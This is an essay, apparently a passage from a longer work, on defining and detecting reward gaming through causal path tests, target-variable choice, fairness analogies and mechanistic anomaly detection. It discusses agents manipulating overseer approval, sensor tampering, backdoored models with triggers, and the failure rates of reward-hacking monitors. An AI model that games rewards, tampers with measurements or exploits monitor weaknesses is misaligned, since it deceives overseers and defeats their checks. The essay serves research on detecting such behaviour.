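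The agent also keeps an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a poor action look promising to the overseer who rates it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to divide a task into steps small enough for the overseer to judge. They don't know how short the steps would have to be for a very capable agent, which might do serious harm in a single short step.

The theorem also does not guarantee that a MONA agent will never game over several steps. An agent might take the first step of an exploit because it earns approval for other reasons, then find at the next step that the rest of the exploit earns reward immediately. The approval agent in the apple game did much the same when it came across the blocks. Farquhar and colleagues expect such accidents to be rare in the real world, where many-step exploits are hard to find without planning.

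## Does choosing the target variable bring the designer's intent back in?

Like a path-specific objective, the path test leaves a choice to the designer, in this case which variable is the target. The test was meant to make "without doing what the designer wanted" precise. If choosing the target requires knowing what the designer wanted, the definition may only have moved the vagueness into that choice.

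As an argument, the objection runs as follows:

1. Whether an agent games under the path test depends on which variable is the target.
2. A causal influence diagram marks the decision and the reward, but the target is an ordinary chance node. Nothing in the graph or the equations sets it apart.
3. The only reason to call a chance node the target is that the designer wants the outcome it represents.
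4. The path test therefore relies on the designer's intent, just as the divergence test does.

In the summary example, the paths A → Y → R and A → T → R have the same shape. If the designer had wanted confident summaries and hadn't cared about accuracy, T would be the target and getting the facts right would be the bypass. Between 4 and 6 of the 8 points for an accurate, confident summary would then count as gaming, although the arrows and equations would be unchanged.

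If the target is the reward itself, every path from the action to the reward reaches the target, so nothing counts as gaming. People do sometimes have this target. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when researchers use Atari games to test whether a learning algorithm can solve difficult tasks, it doesn't matter to them whether the agent exploits a loophole. At the other extreme, the target is for the agent to do the task the way the designer expected. Any other successful method then gets its reward by bypassing the target. AlphaGo's 37th move, which no expert expected, would count as gaming, though it wouldn't if the target were winning the game.

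### The red block and the blue block

In the Lego task, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the robot arm wasn't touching the block. Turning the red block upside down puts its bottom face on top. If the two blocks are the same size, that face is then about as high as it would be if the red block were stacked on the blue one.

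Stacking and flipping both affect the height of the face, and that height determines the reward. If the target is the height, both actions go through it and flipping is just an easy solution. If the target is the red block resting on the blue one, flipping bypasses it. The table adds a hypothetical third action, in which the arm puts the red block on the blue one upside down. Heights are measured in blocks, and the baseline action leaves the red block standing on the tabletop.

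| Action | Reward | Bypassing gain if the target is the height of the face | If the target is red on blue | If the target is red on blue, right way up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack the red block properly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip it on the table | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Put it on the blue block upside down | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The upside-down stack earns the most reward, and whether it counts as reward gaming depends on which target variable the designer chooses. Krakovna and colleagues say a fuller reward would have to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. They warn that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions. A designer could just as easily miss one when choosing the target variable.

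In one respect, naming a target is still easier than writing a reward. The reward function has to score every position the arm reaches in training, whereas a person can apply the target to a few disputed cases by looking at them. A designer who forgot to specify which way up the block should be would probably notice the omission in a photograph of the result.

### A reader who understands

In the summary example, the designer might say that the real aim was to help the reader understand the article, not accuracy itself. Accuracy still matters, because a reader can't learn what an article says from a false summary. But an accurate summary may be easier to follow without hedges, in which case tone has a path to reward through the target: A → T → understanding → R.

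In the earlier example, the reader's helper catches every error, so a confident tone adds 4 points to an accurate summary and nothing to an inaccurate one. All 4 points bypass the target if the target is accuracy, but none do if the target is understanding and the reader awards the points because they understood the article better.

The original reader also gives 2 points to a confident summary that is wrong. If understanding, measured in points, is U = 4Y + 2YT, the reader's formula becomes R = U + 2T. The accurate, confident summary then gains 6 points through understanding and 2 through the bypass. When accuracy was the target, the bypass was worth anything from 2 to 4 points, because accuracy and tone earned 2 points jointly. With understanding as the target, those joint points count toward understanding, so the bypass is worth exactly 2.

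However, the designer can't make tone a legitimate way to raise the score just by announcing a new target. Whether a confident tone improves understanding is a question of fact, which a researcher could test by quizzing readers. If confident summaries get higher scores but their readers do no better on the quiz, tone's effect on the score bypasses understanding too.

### Baselines, means and points of view

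The path test also needs a baseline action, and choosing one takes a similar kind of judgement. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, describe someone who usually leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6:00, but one day gets home at 6:10 because of unusually bad traffic. People blame the traffic, not the decision to leave at 5:30 instead of 5:20, because they compare the day with a normal one. But "normal" can mean statistically common, typical, socially conventional or morally required. A modeller might choose a plain guess as the baseline for a summary because untrained models usually write plain guesses. Someone who thinks the reader is owed accurate facts would choose the plain accurate summary instead.

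The methods for removing incentives depend on similar decisions, such as which state to treat as delicate and which intended-RF conditions the agent must respect. Farquhar and colleagues note that a state is sometimes delicate only because the designers chose to divide up responsibilities, much as a judge may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

The designer may also object to how the agent reached the target, as with the push into the river, which the path test doesn't flag. The designer could change the target to "reaches the ice cream in time without harming anyone", which would make the push a bypass. But each such condition brings the target closer to "does the task in a way I approve of", so what counts as gaming depends less on the diagram. It seems clearer to keep a separate list of unacceptable means.

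It also matters whose aims the target represents. Miller and colleagues note that calling a response gaming or improvement often reflects a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever operates the system. They cite Ziewitz's 2019 study of how people come to see search engine optimisation as ethical or unethical, and a 2019 argument by Burrell and colleagues that gaming can be a legitimate way to exert some control over a decision rule. For example, a good programmer who does badly in tests might memorise the standard questions. The company may call this gaming, while the programmer may see it as correcting the test's mistake.

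### Which influences are unfair?

Researchers who study discrimination have a closely related problem. Their diagrams have a protected trait, such as sex or race, in place of the action, and a decision about a person in place of the reward. The usual example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) reports that the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but that the gap vanished within departments. Women had applied more often to departments with few places relative to the number of applicants. Sex could therefore affect admission along two paths, one direct and one through the choice of department.

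*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) defines unresolved discrimination by a test that is almost the same as the path test. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a directed path leads to it from the trait without passing through a resolving variable, which is a variable that the trait influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". If we replace the trait with the action, the decision with the reward and the resolving variable with the target, such a path is a bypassing path.

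Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptic's viewpoint, because every path is suspect unless someone has approved a variable on it. From the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it runs through a variable, such as a person's name, that someone has labelled a proxy for the trait. Path-specific objectives resemble the benevolent approach, since they block only the paths through variables that someone has named as delicate. The graph doesn't supply the labels in either approach. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), which includes this work as a chapter, treats "deliberate judgment calls" as central to the proposal.

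Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect along "disallowed" paths and treat human intuition as the gold standard for judging whether a method is fair. They call the choice of paths "a domain specific issue". For example, hiring fewer women because of a fitness test may be fair for construction work but not for accounting.

Even researchers who agree about the facts of the Berkeley case can label its paths differently. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, wrote that the effect of gender through department choice "is not unfair". Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, wrote that it could be fair or unfair. If women had been discouraged from applying to some departments, the effect might be unfair on society's part but fair on the college's. It would be unfair on the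 college's part if the college had lowered admission rates in departments because women chose them.

The causal analysis is still necessary once these judgements are made. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even after someone has specified the resolving variables, statistical relationships in the data can't in general show whether a decision rule discriminates. Two causal graphs can produce the same data when only one contains an unresolved path.

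Nabi and Shpitser give an example with invented hiring data, in which employers hire 6.0% of applicants with a criminal conviction and 5.2% of those without one. These similar rates hide the effect of convictions, because nearly all the men in the data have convictions, nearly all the women don't, and the employers prefer men. If convictions were assigned at random, employers would hire 3.5% of the people who had one and 12.5% of those who didn't. So two people who had agreed beforehand that a conviction shouldn't affect hiring could still have been badly wrong about whether it did.

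Once the causal paths are labeled fair or unfair, a moral disagreement can become a choice between tests. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) shows that, in the setting it studies, one path-dependent definition of fairness amounts to checking whether sex and admission are independent within each department. Someone who also considers the path through department choice unfair would need a different test, such as comparing the overall admission rates of men and women.

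Drawing the paths can also expose a judgement that both sides of a dispute made without noticing. COMPAS is a tool that some US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 44.9% of black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23.5% of white ones. The tool's developer replied that defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both sides used the record of who reoffended as the standard. Chiappa and Isaac object that police concentrate on certain neighbourhoods, so race may affect the record along an unfair path. The equivalent mistake in defining reward gaming is to choose a measurement of the outcome as the target instead of the outcome itself, such as the reader's impression of accuracy instead of accuracy.

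### Variables that can't be separated

The reply to the intent objection will depend on separating the choice of target from the causal facts, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that this is always possible. Causal diagrams assume modularity, which means that one causal link could change without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that modularity fails when a supposed effect is part of the supposed cause itself. Catholicism doesn't cause belief in the Pope's authority, for example, because that belief is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. Likewise, they say, the fact that more men than women apply to study maths is part of what sex means in our society. If that pattern disappeared, sex would no longer be the same social category, so it makes little sense to ask about its direct effect with department choices held fixed.

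This criticism has little force in the Lego task, because neither block's position is part of what defines the other block. But it does apply to summaries. "The drug may help" and "the drug helps" differ in both tone and meaning. If the article reports weak evidence, removing the hedge makes the summary false. The path test requires the score of a summary with the accuracy of the first sentence and the tone of the second, but no such summary is possible. A modeller would have to define tone more narrowly, so that it covered only changes of wording that leave every claim intact.

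This mistake breaks Halpern and Hitchcock's rule that different variables shouldn't stand for logically related events. If one variable records whether Martha says "hello" and another whether she says "hello" loudly, no intervention could make her say it loudly without saying it.

A target can also be too broad. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses an example from Spirtes and Scheines (2004), who argued that manipulating total cholesterol is ambiguous. Total cholesterol includes a kind that raises the risk of heart disease and a kind associated with lower risk, so the effect of changing the total depends on which kind changes. Suppose a designer chooses "quality" as the target for summaries and measures it as Y + T. Setting quality to 1 could mean an accurate summary in a plain tone, which scores 4, or an inaccurate one in a confident tone, which scores 2, so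 the reward gained through quality has no definite value.

Philosophers of causation call the general difficulty the problem of variable choice. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, observes that many methods of causal analysis give different answers depending on which variables a researcher uses, and argues that some choices are better than others. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, shows that adding variables to a model can switch the answer to whether one event actually caused another between yes and no without end, even if the modeller preserves every relationship among the original variables. If the definition of causation takes into account how normal the imagined alternatives are, the answer can change from yes to no, but not back.

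The path test is less vulnerable to this problem than it might seem. The modeller calculates the total gain along the bypassing paths by changing the action while holding the target at its baseline value, which involves only the action, the target and the reward. Adding a node for the reader's beliefs, merging tone with length, or replacing them both with an arrow straight from the action to the reward doesn't change the result. These edits also leave the gain unchanged at the other end of the range, where the target has its actual value. The diagram must still include every real influence and give the target its own node. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, merging rocks and diamonds into one state hid the bypass because it changed the target. For a given action and reward, then, the modeller's judgement matters only in choosing the target and the baseline.

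### Stating the target before the verdict

A defender of the path test can accept that it relies on the designer's intent. The divergence test also needs an intended outcome, so drawing the diagram doesn't add to that reliance. With the same target, the two tests still give different results for both the reader's slip and the editor's corrections.

Relying on intent doesn't make the definition circular either, because the target can be described without the idea of gaming, as in "the red block rests on the blue one." Halpern and Hitchcock answer a similar worry about using causal models to define what caused a particular event. The equations specify what would follow from any intervention, not what actually happened, so a definition based on them doesn't assume what it is trying to explain. They also say that the modeller's choice of variables is subjective but the equations are objective,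 because once the variables are chosen, "*the world* determines which equations" are correct.

This separation makes it easier to criticise a verdict. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject many of the diagrams, but they agree that researchers should put their "theoretical cards on the table", and they note that opponents can redraw a diagram or dispute the label on a path. Halpern and Hitchcock compare this to a trial, where a lawyer who blames faulty brakes for an accident has to justify the model behind that claim, and the opposing lawyer needs to know what counts as a fair attack on it.

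The advantage is greatest when the designer names the target before seeing what the agent does. Suppose the designer of the Lego task writes down "red on blue", sees the upside-down stack and then adds "right way up". The designer may have always wanted this and forgotten to mention it, or may just dislike the solution. The path test can't distinguish the two. But because the first target is on record, other people can see that it changed and ask the designer to apply the new one to earlier cases as well.

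Two people who disagree about whether a confident summary is gaming can also find out what they disagree about. The quiz may settle the matter if both want the reader to understand the article, but it can't if one cares only about accuracy, because then they want different things. A researcher who reports only that "4 points came from gaming" hides this disagreement about the target, because the figure looks like a pure measurement but depends on which target was chosen.

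A researcher could guard against this by giving the result for every reasonable target. Flipping the block on the table is gaming if the target requires the red block to be on the blue one, whichever way up, but not if the target is the height of the face, which nobody wanted for its own sake. AlphaGo's move is gaming only if the target is to play as experts would. The confident tone is harder to classify because accuracy and understanding are both reasonable targets and give different answers. Reporting all these results doesn't provide the objective dividing line that Krakovna and colleagues said was missing, since someone still has to decide which targets are reasonable. But people may agree more easily on a short list of reasonable targets than on a single correct one.

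The diagram helps least when the target is a word everyone can support, such as "quality" or "helpfulness", because people who want different things can agree on the word and still disagree about whether it applies to a particular summary. A single target can also hide a conflict between the people a system affects. If a video platform wants clicks and its viewers want videos worth watching, a clickbait title that gets clicks achieves the platform's target but bypasses the viewers' target. Both could agree about every arrow in the diagram and still disagree about whether the title games the system.

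## Can gaming be recognised without naming a target variable?

A designer who can't define a good summary may still be able to point to some good ones. Another way to look for gaming is to start from such examples and work out why they score well. A new summary is suspect if it scores well for a different reason. This method, called mechanistic anomaly detection, doesn't require anyone to mark a target variable in a diagram.

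### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ARC works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI system to reveal what it knows but doesn't report.

In Christiano's example, a diamond's owner keeps it in a vault and watches it through cameras. An AI model predicts what the cameras will show, and the owner uses its predictions to choose a plan for protecting the diamond. Under a given plan, the cameras may show a diamond in the vault because the real one is still there, or because someone tampers with the cameras or leaves a fake. In the path test's terms, the diamond's presence is the target and tampering is a bypass.

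The owner also has a set of trusted examples, in which the diamond appeared on camera and really was there. Suppose the model predicts a steady picture in these cases because the diamond's atoms keep the same arrangement and so reflect light the same way from one frame to the next. In a new case, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture doesn't change, but the old explanation no longer applies, because the arrangement of atoms changed.

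Christiano suggests that it may be impossible to steal the diamond while the picture stays the same for the normal reason. Even replacing the diamond with an atom-for-atom copy would not achieve this. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance that happens to end in the same arrangement.

### What counts as an explanation

An explanation of why the model predicts a steady diamond has to show how the model's internal calculation produces this pattern from its inputs. It isn't enough to say that training rewarded accurate predictions, because that is equally true when the model accurately predicts the result of tampering. Christiano doesn't expect a proof, which seems out of reach for anything as complicated as a simulation of physics. A weaker argument would be enough, one that supports a good estimate but could turn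 out to be wrong.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, study a hypothetical algorithm that would use such arguments. It takes a mathematical quantity Y and an argument π, and returns an estimate G(Y | π). They argue that it shouldn't be able to predict its own errors:

G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0.

For example, if the argument already implied that the estimate was 3 too low, the algorithm should have added the 3. Barriers to building an accurate estimator were found in two estimation problems, so the notion of explanation remains unfinished.

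Given an explanation, the proposed check has four steps:

1. Divide the explanation of the trusted examples into separate reasons, and work out how much of the pattern each accounts for.
2. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share that tampering or other bad reasons could account for in the trusted examples.
3. List every set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the pattern. Any of these sets might contain all the good reasons.
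4. For a new case, find the set that explains it least well. If that set doesn't explain the case, flag it.

Here is an invented example with ε at 1%:

| Why the diamond appears on camera | Share of trusted examples | A new case with this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | accepted |
| The lock stops a thief | 9.5% | accepted |
| Something the owner doesn't understand | 0.5% | flagged |

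The first two reasons together account for 99.5% of the trusted examples, so they might be the only good reasons. They don't explain a case of the third kind, so the check flags it. The lock belongs to every set on the list, because the other two reasons together account for only 90.5%. The check would also flag a case whose reason never occurred in the trusted examples.

The third reason could be harmless, such as a guard walking past and scaring the thief away. The check can't distinguish a rare good reason from tampering, and if the pattern had many good reasons, each rarer than ε, the check could flag an ordinary case. Christiano thinks a small enough ε makes this problem manageable.

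### Good solutions that nobody has seen before

Novel solutions are a more serious problem for the check. Suppose that nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted examples. If the AI system then stops a real thief with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the check may flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering. It might also flag a novel Go move like AlphaGo's move 37.

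Christiano suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, as a possible remedy. In the trusted examples, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there. They still agree for that reason when a clever defence keeps the diamond in place. If a robber tampers with both sensors, the readings agree for a different reason, one that isn't part of the explanation for the trusted examples. The owner could therefore accept an unfamiliar plan as long as the sensors still agree because the diamond is there. Christiano put this idea aside until the details of explanations were clearer.

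*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) makes a similar distinction with causal graphs that have separate nodes for a quantity and its measurement. A change in what produces the quantity, such as the clever defence, can affect everything downstream of it, while a measurement fault, such as a faulty camera, changes only the reading. The paper calls only the first kind a mechanistic anomaly, although here it is the harmless one. But such a graph already has a node for the diamond's presence, which the owner hoped to avoid naming.

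### Can two mechanisms always be told apart?

Even with a perfect notion of explanation, we might have no practical way to tell which reason applies in a given case. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this problem with the Fermat test for prime numbers. A number n passes the test if, for a randomly chosen smaller number a, dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a.

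Every prime passes for every choice of a, and so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560. Primes and Carmichael numbers therefore pass for different reasons, and the test doesn't distinguish between them. Someone using it to search for a prime with some unusual property might get a Carmichael number instead, just as a search for good camera pictures might lead to tampering.

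Better tests can separate the two kinds of number, but mathematicians didn't find them until the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive them automatically from the Fermat test. Christiano knew of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms lead to the same result and no efficient method can tell them apart. He still saw only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. If the claim is false, studying the model's internals may not help either, since there might be no efficient way to tell the mechanisms apart. One alternative is to make sensors so robust that tampering is harder than doing the task.

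Progress since then has mostly been on finding explanations. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account of the Alignment Research Center's current plan, a researcher there writes that mechanistic anomaly detection would cure reward hacking if it worked, but that nobody has turned the hope into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture" and it is "mostly on the back burner". In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who has returned to run the organisation, gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding one for a neural network is practical.

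### Experiments with known answers

Even without a theory of explanation, experimenters can build cases in which they know why each good result arose, hide that information from a detector, and test how well the detector recovers it. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen case of one kind above a randomly chosen one of the other. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

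Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four text datasets in which each example has several measurements of one outcome. In the trusted examples, the measurements were always right. In the untrusted examples, they sometimes all indicated success when the outcome hadn't occurred. One dataset recreated the vault in short computer programs, with 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. In a tenth of the untrusted examples, the measurements falsely indicated that the diamond was there. The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements, then tried to separate real successes from false ones without using the true labels. For comparison, they also trained detectors on the true labels.

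| Collection | Trusted examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | programs built only from simple actions | four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | stories in simple language | the best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Texts edited according to rules | a separate set of rules, without look-alike edits | the best method beat the baselines but fell well short of the comparison detector |
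| Correctness of short programs | programs of at most four lines | no method closed much of the gap to the comparison detector |

The best method on the stories and the edited texts learned from cases where the measurements disagreed, so it needed more than one sensor, as with the pressure plate.

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model with "Bob" in the prompt accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They then fitted a detector to the model's internal activity on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case was from that activity. The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 94%,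 ranging from 78% on science questions to 100% on several kinds of arithmetic.

The detector may have been reacting partly to the names. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced Alice and Bob with sixteen names each. They trained their detectors on four of the Alice-like names and tested them on the other twelve, along with twelve Bob-like names. With one detector that they ran on both versions, the extra names made detection easier on only one task and often made it much harder. The table gives the average AUROC over all their detectors for four of the tasks.

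| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86% | 93% |
| Multiplication | 89% | 92% |
| City populations | 91% | 49% |
| Whether a review is positive | 49% | 53% |

Llama had learned to answer differently for the two groups of names in all four tasks, so there was a difference for the detectors to find. The population task was unusually hard to generalise from because the correct answer happened to be yes on every easy question and no on every hard one. The reviews had no such flaw, but the detectors still did little better than chance on them with either model. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all the models and tasks.

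A newer method does much better on a different problem, detecting backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model misbehave when it meets a certain trigger. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's parameters and record how each one affects the model's error on the trusted examples and on the new case. If the same mechanism produces both answers, the errors should rise and fall together. One model they tested gave a hostile reply whenever a user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The method detected these replies with an AUROC of 98%, while four older methods scored between 45% and 76%. It reached at least 98% in every language model test.

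Those models had a separate mechanism because the researchers built it in, and gaming that arises in ordinary training may be less distinct. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) studies reward hacking itself and finds that signs of it often appear in a model's internal activity before the final output. But it covers only one benchmark and relies on classifiers, which have to learn from examples that someone has already sorted.

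An agent's actions alone may not be enough to recognise gaming. In a test in *BenchShield* (2026), a language model read the task, the agent's transcript and the final result, and judged whether the agent had hacked its reward. It was right 36.4% of the time, which is worse than chance. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65% of the hacking runs and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate ones. It had no record of how the reward arose. The transcript shows what the agent attempted, but other records are needed to tell whether the attempt affected the reward.

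### What the trusted examples decide

A record of training can't replace trusted examples, however detailed it is. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for models that train on the verdicts of an automatic checker. The checker could give the same verdicts in a world where every answer it accepts is correct and in a world where some are wrong. Training would then leave the same record in both worlds, including the model's parameters and every update to them. A monitor that uses only this record would therefore raise an alarm equally often in both.

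The proof allows for any pattern of right and wrong answers. A person reading the answers would find some patterns far more plausible than others, but only by drawing on knowledge of what a correct answer is. Moya and colleagues add such knowledge through audits, which reveal whether particular accepted answers are correct. In their experiment with a language model, ordinary training raised the reward while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the fall.

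In mechanistic anomaly detection, this knowledge comes from the choice of trusted examples, which largely takes the place of choosing a target. Suppose the designer in the summary example trusts a set of accurate summaries in a plain tone, each of which scores 4. An accurate, confident summary that scores 8 then gets its extra 4 points for a new reason. But if all the trusted summaries are accurate and confident, tone is part of the normal explanation for a score of 8. An explanation that left out tone would lose half the points, far more than a small ε allows. Points gained through tone then look normal, even the 2 points that a confident guess earns.

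The choice of sensors has a similar effect. If the designer compares the reader's score with a fact-checker's report, the shared cause is accuracy. If the designer compares it with a quiz for readers instead, the shared cause may be understanding. Accuracy and understanding led to different verdicts on the confident summary when the designer had to name a target, so the intent objection applies here too.

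Choosing examples may still be easier than defining a target. The owner of the diamond doesn't need to describe every form of tampering, and the check could flag a bypass that nobody had thought to draw in a diagram. But the owner has to trust the reasons behind the examples as well as the results. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that such examples may be hard to obtain. Mallen and Belrose point out that a model might always use a mechanism that doesn't track the truth, but give wrong answers only where nobody can check them. The CoinRun agent's training levels, for instance, would have looked like good trusted examples, although the agent wasn't running to get the coin.

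A flag also shows only that the reason is unusual. If the AI system protects the diamond in a new way, someone still has to check whether the diamond is in the vault and decide whether that is all the owner wanted.
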